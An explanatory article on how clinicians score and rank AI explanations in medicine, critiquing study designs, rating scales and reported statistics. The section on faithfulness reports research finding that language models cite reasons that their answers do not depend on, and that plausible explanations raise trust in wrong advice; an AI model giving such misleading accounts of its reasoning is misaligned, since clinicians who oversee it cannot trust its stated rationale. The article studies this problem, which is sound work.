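# How clinicians score and rank AI explanations for helpfulness and trust, and where such studies mislead

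## What a clinician judges when rating an AI explanation

Many medical AI systems explain their predictions, and the researchers who build them often evaluate these explanations by asking clinicians to rate them. This research usually defines an explanation broadly, as anything a system shows its user to account for an output, such as highlighted words, a list of similar patients, or a paragraph of reasons.

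*Rationalizing Medical Relation Prediction from Corpus-level Statistics* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts which drugs treat which diseases. In one case, the model correctly predicted that cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, may treat bacterial infection, and it listed five reasons: cefuroxime, a cephalosporin, may treat infectious diseases; it may treat viral syndrome; it may treat low-grade fever; it may prevent low-grade fever; and sulbactam, a drug that doctors combine with some antibiotics, may treat low-grade fever. A single physician judged the reasons behind thirty such predictions, scoring each reason from 0 (not helpful) to 3 (very helpful) by how much it helped them trust the prediction.

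Infectious disease is a sensible reason to give the antibiotic cefuroxime, but viral syndrome is a wrong one, since antibiotics do nothing against viruses. The fever reasons are harder to grade because fever often comes with infection, but a doctor gives cefuroxime for the infection and not for the fever. Perhaps they deserve a 1. The physician's score could mean that the reason sounds right, that the model really used it, that it would change a treatment decision, or just that the physician likes the model a little better after reading it.

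In these studies, each reason is a rationale, the five together are a rationale set, and the grade for one explanation is its helpfulness score. The scale from 0 to 3 is ordinal, meaning its grades have an order but the step from 0 to 1 need not be as large as the step from 2 to 3.

### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a weight for or against the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and illustrated it with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis, "no fatigue" counts against it, and the doctor sees all three with their weights. To get the weights, LIME makes many copies of the record with random pieces missing and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum *g* to the model's outputs *f* by making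 this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one altered copy, and π(z) increases as that copy gets closer to the original. The sum therefore only has to approximate the model near this one patient.

SHAP, another common method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. For a model of kidney injury, SHAP might show that a patient's creatinine level added twelve percentage points to the risk and age added three. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that either method shows a doctor which features mattered but not what associations the model has learned about them.

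Word highlights often come from attention, the weights by which a neural network gives parts of a text more or less influence. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) discusses a system that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns diagnosis and procedure codes from a list of 8,922. For a pneumonia code, it might highlight "right lower lobe infiltrate". Researchers still argue over whether attention weights reflect what a prediction was actually based on. The counterpart for images is a heat map, such as a coloured patch over part of a chest X-ray.

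Other explanations use past cases, medical relations or written reasons instead of marking parts of the input. A model that warns of sepsis can show three earlier patients with a similar pulse, temperature and white cell count, and their outcomes. Wang and colleagues' model produces relation triples, which are short statements that link two medical terms ("cefuroxime – may treat – infectious diseases"). A large language model writes its reasons in sentences, such as "This is probably appendicitis, because the pain began near the navel and moved to the lower right." Some newer systems combine forms. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), one method computes the attributions and a language model turns them into prose, so either step can introduce an error.

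### Five things a rating might capture

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person who knows the subject. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what made the model give its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) emphasized this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because they found that many researchers confused the two. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) had similarly distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user.

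A rating might also measure usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps the clinician make a better decision, or stated trust, which is the trust the clinician reports when asked. A researcher might also take the rating as a sign of reliance, which is following the AI's advice.

An explanation can easily convince a doctor without describing what the model used. Suppose a hospital model predicts a blood clot in the lung for a woman who had a hip replaced four days ago, and its written explanation cites the operation, a swollen calf and a fast pulse. Any doctor would find that convincing, but the model never used those signs. It predicted a clot because her doctor ordered a CT scan of the lung arteries an hour ago, and in the old records it learned from, patients with such an order often turned out to have clots. The prediction would disappear if the scan order were deleted from her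 record, but would stay the same if the operation, the swollen calf and the fast pulse were deleted instead.

The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful. It also isn't much use to the doctor, who already knew about those signs and ordered the scan because of them. If a researcher asks how much the explanation helps her trust the prediction, she may well give it a 3, which counts as high stated trust. But she doesn't rely on the prediction at all. Blood thinners are risky so soon after surgery, so she waits for the scan.

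Suppose she sees the true reason instead, "scan ordered". She would probably score it 0, since an order is not evidence of a clot. Yet it is the more useful of the two explanations, because it shows her that the model's prediction only reflects her own suspicion. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a similar case, a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, and note that an explanation listing the ID would reveal the problem immediately. When clinicians are asked how much an explanation *helps* them trust a prediction, it is unclear how they should score one that is useful because it lowers their trust.

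Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no rater, however expert, can judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model's workings, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Their example is a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

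Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, often by deleting a cited reason from the input and checking whether the answer changes. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with six language models and 150 medical exam questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited her facial features and heart defect among its reasons. It changed its answer when the researchers removed the heart defect from the question, but not when they removed the facial features. Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. In a test of three commercial models by Afolabi and colleagues, the figure was about 10% for single steps of reasoning.

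Those figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. If a case holds several clues that point the same way, a model may use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly treats measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions and different tests can lead to different conclusions. Even so, a physician reading the newborn's case could not tell from the text alone which reasons the model's answer depended on.

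Trust also covers several different judgments. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in general. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) distinguishes reliance, specific trust and general trust, and criticizes evaluations that treat trust as the same thing as satisfaction or plausibility. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Stated trust is an unreliable measure of appropriate reliance because explanations can also raise trust in incorrect advice, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies that found explanations raised clinicians' trust.

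Herman worried about a whole field choosing its methods by human ratings. People tend to trust a model that matches their expectations, so when those expectations are wrong, a less faithful explanation can score higher than a more faithful one. Researchers publish and imitate the methods that score well, so the bias may build up over time without anyone intending it.

### Scoring one explanation or comparing several

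In the scoring format, the clinician sees one explanation and grades it. The scale may have four steps, as in the cephalosporin case, or five, or only two. The clinician who assessed the system for diagnosis and procedure codes used two, marking each highlighted passage as informative or not. In the comparison format, the clinician sees two or more explanations of the same prediction and ranks them or picks a favourite. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of maternal health risk in Bangladesh, 14 clinicians chose among types of explanation on three cases and preferred a hybrid type in 30 of the 42 choices.

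Comparing two explanations spares the clinician from deciding what a "2" means, but it shows only which one the clinician prefers, and that one may still be poor. Many studies therefore let the rater choose neither and record a tie. Since a tie can mean that both explanations are good, it helps to record separately when the rater finds both unhelpful.

Studies ask clinicians to rate explanations because other people cannot check the content. Wood-Doughty and colleagues note that an explanation plausible to an expert may not be plausible to a layperson. The greater danger is an explanation that is plausible only to a layperson. For example, "cefuroxime may treat viral syndrome" sounds fine to someone who does not know that cefuroxime is an antibiotic. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three language models' answers to thirty health questions from an online forum.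 The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. But the physicians graded medical accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople graded trustworthiness and ease of understanding, so expertise may not account for the whole gap.

Clinicians are expensive and busy, so the samples are small. Wang and colleagues remark that evaluation by medical experts is harder than evaluation by ordinary annotators, and they looked for a physician who understood the algorithms and had the time. A study with only one rater can't measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same judgment, usually corrected for chance. Some researchers use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades explanations in place of a person. Many others skip expert review. The systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence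 in dental imaging* found that clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 of 61 studies. Only 16 included a reader study, which in its stricter form is an experiment where clinicians decide on real or realistic cases with and without AI help.

### Where the trust question came from

The question "does this help you trust the prediction?" started outside medicine. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on heat maps for image recognition, 54 online workers saw explanations from two models that had made the same prediction, and rated which model seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. One model was known to be more accurate, so the question had a right answer, and on average the workers favoured that model. The test in *Grad-CAM++* (2017) had no right answer. Thirteen people with no knowledge of the field looked at 250 images and picked the heat map that best described the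 object, or chose "same". Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08, and "same" 84.23. The paper reports this as evidence of greater trust in the model, although picking the map that best fits an object is closer to a judgment of plausibility.

The ranking task later used in medicine comes from *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018). Eleven graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning class, looked at nine predictions, three each about film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs. For each prediction, they ranked explanations from four methods by how much each made them trust the model. The paper's own method, which groups words or pixels into a hierarchy, ranked highest on the reviews and the photographs, averaging 3.5 out of a possible 4 on the photographs. The results for digits were inconclusive.

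All nine examples were correct predictions, and the instructions told the students that they came from "the good model". More trust was therefore always the right response, so the ranking could not show whether any method would help a person notice a mistake. In a harder task in the same survey, the students had to pick the more accurate of two models from their explanations. On the photographs, only the new method beat guessing, but its advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). The corresponding differences in the trust ranking were significant (p below 0.005). Part of that contrast may arise because a choice between two models provides less information than a ranking of four explanations.

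*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) reused the ranking for other language models. Wang and colleagues then cited both papers when they asked their physician how helpful each reason was "for you to trust the prediction". They replaced the students with a medical expert and the film reviews with drugs and diseases, but they too showed only correct predictions.

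## One physician, thirty predictions: a scoring and ranking study in detail

The model that Wang and colleagues built in 2020 is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still evaluate explanations in much the same way. In *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on finding new uses for existing drugs, two life sciences graduates read ten pairs of explanations and scored from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with each explanation. Each pair had one from the paper's own method and one from an older method, and the paper's method did better in all ten pairs. Wang and colleagues' evaluation is similar in size and purpose, and their appendix reproduces the form the physician filled in, so a reader can follow most of the procedure.

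### How the model finds its reasons

The model starts from a table of counts rather than from patients' notes. Other researchers had compiled the table from 20 million clinical notes at Stanford's hospitals. It covers 52,804 medical terms and shows how often two terms appear in one patient's records within a day. A high count doesn't show how the terms are related, because a drug appears alongside both the diseases it treats and the side effects it causes. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model on known examples of five relations, such as "may treat" and "causes", from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database of medical terms.

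Suppose the model has to decide whether heparin, a blood thinner, may treat a heart attack. It first picks 32 terms that tend to go with heparin and 32 that tend to go with heart attacks. It then pairs each term in one list with each term in the other, which makes 1,024 pairs, and estimates what relation, if any, holds within each pair. Finally, it gives every pair a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes a yes or no from the weighted pairs. The importance of a possible reason is

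importance = weight of the pair × estimated probability of the relation

and the five relation triples with the highest importance become the rationale set. The prediction itself draws on all 1,024 pairs, and the paper does not report how much of the total weight the top five usually carry. If they carry little, a physician could find all five convincing and still know little about how the model reached its answer.

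Because the model estimates these relations, some are false, such as the claim that an antibiotic treats viral syndrome. Wang and colleagues call this the open-world setting, since it allows for true relations that no database contains yet. They compared it with a closed-world version, which can only use relations already in UMLS. Every closed-world reason is therefore an established fact, though it may have little to do with the prediction.

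The closed-world version also predicts less well than the open-world version. Its F1 score on "may treat" was 0.709, against 0.805. F1 accounts for both missed relations and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Twelve other models were also tested for accuracy, but they give little or no explanation of their predictions, so the physician compared explanations from only two versions of the same model.

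### What the physician did

The physician had nine years of clinical experience and a fellowship in clinical informatics. Before the rating, the researchers explained how the model recalls associated terms and recognizes relations between them, and the physician agreed that this was one way the model could gain their trust. The researchers then randomly picked thirty correct "may treat" predictions.

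For each prediction, the physician first said whether they were familiar with the two terms (yes, no or "kind of"). They then saw two sets of reasons, headed Model A and Model B, and scored each reason by how much it helped them trust the prediction, with 1 meaning "a little helpful" and 2 meaning "helpful". Finally, they ranked the two sets by how much each helped them overall, for example A > B. They could also reject both by writing A = B = 0.

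The appendix shows the form for heparin and heart attacks, with five reasons in each set. Set A includes the claims that metabolic alkalosis, an imbalance in the blood's acidity, may prevent a heart attack, and that right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring, may treat one. Both claims are wrong, though they are about heart attacks. Set B includes the claims that doctors should not give glyburide, a diabetes drug, to patients with insulin-dependent diabetes, or morphine to patients with respiratory depression. These are true but unrelated to heparin. The form does not label the two versions, but set B looks like the closed-world one.

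A physician might well score all ten of these reasons 0. A more generous one might give set A some credit for relevance, or set B some credit for accuracy. The question about trust doesn't specify whether relevance or accuracy should count.

In each ranking, the researchers gave one point to the set that ranked higher and none to the other. In a tie, neither set got a point, so the physician could reject both. The earlier trust rankings by Singh and colleagues and in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* didn't allow this, so an explanation could come first without anyone finding it helpful. The option to reject both sets was a real improvement, and the physician used it often.

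### The results

| | Open-world reasons | Closed-world reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the set ranked higher | 17 | 5 |
| Average sum of scores per case (out of 15) | 6.14 | 2.24 |
| Average maximum score per case (out of 3) | 2.04 | 0.77 |

The other eight cases were ties. In seven of them, almost a quarter of the 30 cases, the physician found the two sets equally unhelpful. This is easy to miss because the paper's table contains only the 17 wins and 5 losses, and the seven cases appear in a footnote. Whether the 17-to-5 result could be due to chance depends partly on how a statistical test treats the ties.

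The open-world reasons also score higher individually. They average about 1.2 each (the average sum divided by five), slightly better than "a little helpful", while the closed-world reasons average about 0.45.

Relevance is the most likely reason that guesses beat facts. The closed-world version can choose only from facts in UMLS, and if none of them has much to do with heparin, it offers glyburide. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute its weaker predictions to known facts covering too few of the possible reasons.

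A second printed case shows how many different things a physician might value in a reason. The model correctly predicted that azelastine, an allergy drug, may treat perennial allergic rhinitis, a year-round nasal allergy. Its five reasons were that Astepro, pseudoephedrine, ciclesonide, overbite and diclofenac may treat the same condition. Astepro is a brand name for azelastine, so that reason only repeats the prediction. Pseudoephedrine and ciclesonide are sensible reasons, but overbite is a dental problem and diclofenac is a painkiller.

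The physician pointed out that such a list could be clinically useful, and the paper adds that a doctor who knows of two treatments might get the idea of trying a third. Suggesting treatments is a reasonable thing to want from a medical AI, but it is different from helping a doctor trust the prediction about azelastine. It also works only if the doctor can already tell the good entries from the bad ones, because someone who learned about ciclesonide from this list might also wrongly conclude that diclofenac is a treatment.

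### What the sum and the maximum reward

One average in the table uses the sum of each set's scores, and the other uses the maximum. A set of five reasons that each help a little, with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, has a sum of 5 and a maximum of 1. A set with one very helpful reason and four useless ones, with scores of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, has a sum and a maximum of 3. The first set therefore scores higher by sum, and the second by maximum. Wang and colleagues added the maximum because in some cases only a few reasons scored above 0.

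The better summary depends on how doctors would use the list. If a doctor reads until one reason is convincing, the maximum is closer to what matters. If the doctor weighs all five together, the sum is closer, although it counts repeated reasons more than once. Set B in the heparin example contains the fact about glyburide twice, under two names for the same disease, so a physician who found it helpful would have given it credit twice.

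Neither summary penalizes a bad reason. A reason such as "Overbite may treat perennial allergic rhinitis" can't score below 0, the same score as a true but irrelevant fact. Yet such a reason may lead a doctor to doubt the whole model.

Another problem with the maximum is that it rises with the number of reasons. If a rater picked every score at random, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, the best of five scores would average 2.73, well above the 2.04 for the open-world reasons. The 2.04 therefore means little by itself, but comparing it with 0.77 is still informative as long as both sets contain five reasons.

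The paper nevertheless concludes from this figure that the open-world model "generally provides one helpful rationale" per case. An average best score of 2.04 over thirty cases corresponds to about 61 points in total. That total could mean that all thirty cases had a helpful rationale (twenty-nine best scores of 2 and one of 3) or that only sixteen did (sixteen best scores of 3, thirteen of 1 and one of 0). The seven joint rejections suggest that the true number lies in between.

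The paper also defines "helpful" inconsistently. On the form, a 2 counted as helpful, but the sentence about the average maximum defines it as a score above 2, which on a scale of whole numbers means a 3. In the example with twenty-nine 2s, only one case out of thirty would meet that stricter definition. A count of the cases whose best score was at least 2, or exactly 3, would answer the question, but the paper gives only the average.

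### An arithmetic check on the averages

If thirty cases each receive a whole number of points, their average must be a whole number divided by thirty, so some averages are impossible. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses this fact to check published results. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. A reader multiplies the reported average by the number of cases, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of cases, and compares the result with the reported average.

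The check is easy to apply here because it needs no adjustment for the number of reasons per case. The sum of five whole-number scores and the highest of them are both whole numbers.

| Reported average | Multiplied by 30 | Nearest possible averages |
|---|---|---|
| 6.14 | 184.2 | 6.13 and 6.17 |
| 2.24 | 67.2 | 2.23 and 2.27 |
| 2.04 | 61.2 | 2.03 and 2.07 |
| 0.77 | 23.1 | 0.77 |

Whole-number scores averaged over thirty cases can give 0.77, but not 6.14, 2.24 or 2.04. Even if the researchers left the same few cases out of every average, that would not explain the last three figures, because no single number of cases below thirty produces all of them.

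The paper must therefore either omit some detail of the denominators or the scoring, or contain an error in its figures. The physician may have given a few scores between whole numbers, or different averages may cover different cases. The check can't distinguish between these possibilities. Brown and Heathers stress that an inconsistent average gives no information about the true one, and that finding the true one requires the original data. The paper's code repository, *X-MedRELA*, lists four datasets to download, none labelled as the physician's scores.

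Impossible averages like these are common. Of the 71 recent psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could check, about half contained at least one. They requested the data for 21 of the articles, received them for nine, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each of the nine. In Wang and colleagues' table, each impossible figure is only about a hundredth of a point above a possible one, so the mismatch alone is no reason to doubt that the open-world reasons scored higher.

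### What the design leaves open

All these results come from one person. Wang and colleagues refer to "medical experts" in their abstract and conclude in their evaluation that the open-world reasons are more helpful for gaining "expert trust", but thirty cases from one physician can only show how consistently that physician preferred them. In *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, the two graduates both tended to favour the new method but sometimes gave the same method different ratings. A preference may therefore carry over to other raters better than a score does, though two people are too few to be sure. Wang and colleagues also describe their physician as a collaborator, without saying whether the physician was one of the paper's authors.

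The physician saw only correct predictions, as in the ranking by Singh and colleagues, although the model makes many mistakes. Half the pairs in the test data were false, so the researchers could have included some false alarms. For example, the model might have wrongly predicted that an antibiotic may treat influenza, and given as a reason that the antibiotic may treat fever. If the physician had scored that reason 2, the same as a similar reason for a correct prediction, then a 2 would only mean that the reason was persuasive. A score of 0 would have been some evidence that the reasons help a doctor tell good predictions from bad ones. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it included only correct predictions. All thirty cases also concerned "may treat", so they provide no evidence about the other four relations.

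The meaning of "help" is also unclear when the rater already knows the answer. Most physicians know that doctors give heparin to patients with heart attacks, so they trust the prediction before reading any reasons. A physician who has never heard of the drug needs the reasons more but is less able to judge them. Answers to the question about familiarity could have separated these situations, but the paper doesn't report them.

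The conversation before the rating may also have affected the scores. The physician had heard how the model works and had approved of the approach. This could have raised the scores of both sets, since both versions of the model begin by recalling associated terms. It could also have favoured the open-world set, because the physician understood the basics of both algorithms and could probably guess which set consisted of database facts, despite the labels A and B. The paper does not mention whether the two sets swapped places from case to case.

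The ranking came straight after the scoring, on the same form. A physician who has just given set A seven points and set B two is unlikely to rank B higher, if only to be consistent, so the 17 wins are weak as independent confirmation of the higher scores. Cases where the ranking and the summed scores disagreed would be the most informative, because they could show whether the physician judged a set by its total, its best reason or its worst. The paper reports only totals and averages, so a reader can't tell whether any such cases occurred.

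## Scoring explanations one at a time

Everything Wang and colleagues learned from their physician came from rankings and from scores between 0 and 3. A different scale or question might have produced different results from the same physician. An older study helps show why, because it used a very simple scale and one of the methods it compared had no connection to any model.

### Snippets that explain a medical code

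*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML, the system for assigning diagnosis and procedure codes that Wood-Doughty and colleagues later discussed. CAML explains each code with a snippet, the four words of the discharge summary that get the most attention. The study compared these snippets with those from three other methods. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, gives every word a weight for each code, and its snippet is the run of four words with the highest total. The snippet from a convolutional neural network (CNN) without attention contains the words that contributed most to the network's output. Code-description matching selects the four words that most resemble the code's official description, without using a prediction model.

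A physician saw the four snippets for each of 100 predicted codes, with five extra words on either side and without the methods' names. He selected every snippet that adequately explained the presence of the code and could mark any that stood out from the others as highly informative.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Code-description matching | 48 | 20 |
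| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN | 36 | 13 |

Matching did about as well as CAML's own attention. The paper is unclear about whether the first column includes the second. If it does, matching has 48 useful snippets and CAML's attention has 46. If it doesn't, both have 68.

A word search can score this well because the physician was judging the patient's record and not the model. For the code "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML's snippet was about a leaky heart valve, and the physician did not select it. The passage from logistic regression mentioned "systolic dysfunction", and he marked it as highly informative. That passage is good evidence that the patient had the disease, whether or not it influenced any model, so his marks measure only plausibility.

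The comparison also slightly favoured matching because it left out codes whose descriptions shared no words with the discharge summary. Matching finds nothing in these cases, which made up about 12% of the pairs of summaries and codes in the test data. Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out gave matching an unfair advantage. If matching had failed on 12% of the codes and kept its success rate on the rest, its figure would have fallen from 48 to about 42. But CAML's figure might have changed too, since nobody rated its snippets for those codes.

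None of these gaps is large for 100 codes. If two equally good methods were each tested on a separate sample of 100 codes, even a gap of ten, such as the one between CAML and the CNN, would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Here all the methods explained the same codes, so a paired test would be more sensitive. But that test requires the number of codes for which one method succeeded and the other failed, and the paper reports only totals.

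### How many grades

The physician effectively had three grades: not selected, informative and highly informative. The top grade was for snippets that stood out, so whether a snippet received it depended partly on how informative the other snippets were.

A scale with few grades makes differences harder to detect. In *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*, Huh and Gim (2025) simulated two groups of 50 people whose opinions differed by a moderate amount. A standard test detected the difference 69% of the time when opinions were measured exactly, 68% with seven grades, 64% with four, and 51% with two. Doubling each group to 100 people raised the figure for four grades to 91%. A small clinical study therefore gains much more from extra ratings than from a finer scale.

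Finer scales can also make scores more reliable, meaning that more of the variation between scores reflects real differences rather than error. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 Taiwanese students a career interest questionnaire, using answer scales with different numbers of grades. For interest in practical work, reliability rose from 0.63 with five grades to 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine. Across all six types of interest, the gains slowed markedly after seven or eight grades. Each of these figures is based on ten questions. Clinicians usually answer only one question about an explanation, and in the paper's simulations, shorter tests benefited more from extra grades.

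But extra grades only help if people can tell them apart. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* found that people could not reliably distinguish the low and middle grades of a seven-grade scale, and recommends five or six. More grades also leave more room for personal habits, such as always choosing the extremes. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites earlier research in which such habits accounted for a larger share of the variation on a six-grade scale than on a four-grade one. Most of this research concerns people describing themselves, so it's only a rough guide to how clinicians grade explanations. Still, it gives no strong reason to prefer seven grades to four or five when there are few raters.

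### What the grades mean

Some scales label every grade, and others label only the two ends. When only the ends are labelled, one clinician may use a 3 out of 5 to mean "acceptable" and another to mean "mediocre". Labelling every grade reduces this problem but gets harder as the scale gets longer. *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version* suggests that researchers rarely use seven labelled grades partly because they run out of suitable adjectives.

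Even when every grade has an adjective, the scale is imprecise, because "helpful" and "very helpful" mean different things to different people. It is more precise to describe what each grade requires. A 1 could mean "relevant, but I would not mention it to a colleague" and a 2 "I would mention it when defending this diagnosis". In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through clinical cases, two senior clinicians graded each run from 1 to 7, then settled their disagreements by checking the run against standards fixed in advance.

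Instructions matter too. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) describes two sets of ratings of the same computer-written restaurant descriptions. Raters given more detailed instructions agreed with each other more.

### Zeros, midpoints and missing answers

The lowest score on a scale from "not helpful" to "very helpful" is 0. This makes useless explanations easy to count, but misleading explanations get the same score as irrelevant ones. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" can distinguish the two, because clinicians can disagree more or less strongly with a statement such as "This explanation helped me".

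Such scales often have a neutral midpoint. *QLiS*, a paper on a questionnaire for people with schizophrenia, notes that a midpoint suits undecided people but may also tempt others to choose it. Without one, undecided raters have to pick a side, so some of the recorded opinions will be close to guesses.

A more serious problem arises when the midpoint also means "I can't tell". In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated the accuracy, completeness and safety of AI answers with 1 for "disagree", 2 for "unsure" and 3 for "agree". If one psychiatrist is sure that an answer is safe and another is sure that it is dangerous, their average is 2, the same as if both were unsure. Yet an answer that divides them this way needs urgent attention, while one that leaves both unsure may just need a better-informed rater. A survey of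 software engineers, *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (2020), avoided this problem by offering "Don't know" as well as "neither agree nor disagree".

"Not applicable" is different again, because the rater understands the explanation but the question doesn't fit it. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) had clinicians grade advice about glucose readings on six aspects, including whether a patient could act on it. Some of the patients' questions only asked for an explanation, and the researchers had to clarify during the study how to grade those answers.

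These options create missing scores, and how researchers handle them can change the result. Suppose a clinician can't judge four of ten explanations and gives the other six a total of 15 points. The average is 2.5 if the four are left out and 1.5 if they count as zeros. Leaving them out is misleading if they were incomprehensible, but counting them as zeros is unfair if they concerned a specialty the clinician doesn't know. Raters probably also differ in how readily they use such options. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four clinicians reviewed criteria for grading AI advice on hospital patients. One marked 51 criteria as not relevant, while another wrote 71% of the comments but didn't change or add any criteria. Studies should therefore report the number of missing scores for each method and each rater.

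### One question or several

Separate questions about relevance, accuracy and clarity avoid the ambiguity of a single helpfulness score. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, physicians graded the AI answers on five scales and also answered a yes-or-no question about whether each answer contained invented facts. A separate question like this suits rare but serious faults, which would barely change an average score.

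Averaging the separate grades hides the differences between them, just as a single overall grade does. An explanation graded 5 for clarity and 1 for correctness has the same average as one graded 3 for both, but the first may be more dangerous because it states something false clearly.

The names of the questions can also mislead. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that estimates how therapy clients see their relationship with their therapist. Experts graded each other's rationales from 1 to 5, with 3 as the minimum acceptable grade, and the averages were 4.82 for faithfulness, 4.50 for relevance and 4.20 for informativeness. Here faithfulness means that a rationale fits the conversation and the client's own rating, not that it reflects what made a model give its output. The faithfulness average is also so close to the maximum that it leaves almost no room to detect a better rationale. If 82%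 of the grades were 5 and the rest 4, the average and the standard deviation would be about the same as the reported 4.82 and 0.39.

Some recent questionnaires ask about specific uses. *CHORAL* (2026), which concerns forecasts based on patient-recorded data, asks clinicians whether the evidence helped them "appraise the validity" of the forecast and whether the information helped them notice what still needed checking. A clinician could fully agree with both after seeing an explanation that exposed a bad forecast. When clinicians are instead asked how much an explanation helps them trust a prediction, a useful warning may score 0, a problem these questions largely solve.

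Asking more specific questions doesn't make up for a narrow choice of cases. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician graded explanations of whether patients qualified for clinical trials on five criteria, including whether the reasons could be traced to the patient's chart. In each comparison of two systems, both had been wrong on a quarter of the cases, and just one had been wrong on another half. The clinician therefore graded many explanations of wrong decisions, whereas the physician in Wang and colleagues' study saw none.

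### Seven formats for psychosis risk

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven formats for explaining a model's predictions. The model uses interview transcripts to predict whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis, and SHAP measures how much each word contributed. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated the formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

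| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar plot of single words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted words in the text | 2.50 |
| Bar plot of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Selected sentences | 4.25 |
| One written narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom plot with one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |

The raters clearly preferred sentences and narratives to single words. The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that they especially liked graphs combined with text. Across 28 raters, the mean scores of 4.32 and 4.25 reflect a difference of only two points in total (121 versus 119), and the paper found no significant differences among the four formats that contain sentences or narratives.

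Five clinicians also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each format matched the way they would understand symptoms and how clinically intuitive it was. The two average ratings for a format never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the second question added little to the first.

High ratings for interpretability don't show that the narratives are accurate. A language model wrote them, and an automatic check flagged 6.76% of their statements as contradicted. A clinician who sees only the finished narrative could easily find such a statement clear.

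The main statistical test has a puzzling detail. The paper reports a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the formats while allowing for the fact that some people give higher ratings than others. The result is F(6, 28) = 26.485, where F compares the variation between formats with the leftover variation. The first number in brackets is the number of formats minus one. The second, the error degrees of freedom, measures how much information there is about the leftover variation, and in this kind of test it should be

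(formats − 1) × (raters − 1)

The degrees of freedom would then be 6 × 27 = 162 for 28 raters, or 6 × 4 = 24 for five, not 28. The 28 could come from treating 35 ratings from five people as if 35 different people had given them, since 35 − 7 = 28, or from entering the number of raters in place of the degrees of freedom.

The averages can't come from five people, because they would all be multiples of 0.2. Six of the seven are possible with 28 raters. The seventh, 4.08, falls between the possible values 4.07 and 4.11, but a few missing answers would explain it. The table is therefore probably based on 28 people, but it is unclear what data the test used. The gap between single words and written text is so large that a corrected test would very likely find it too.

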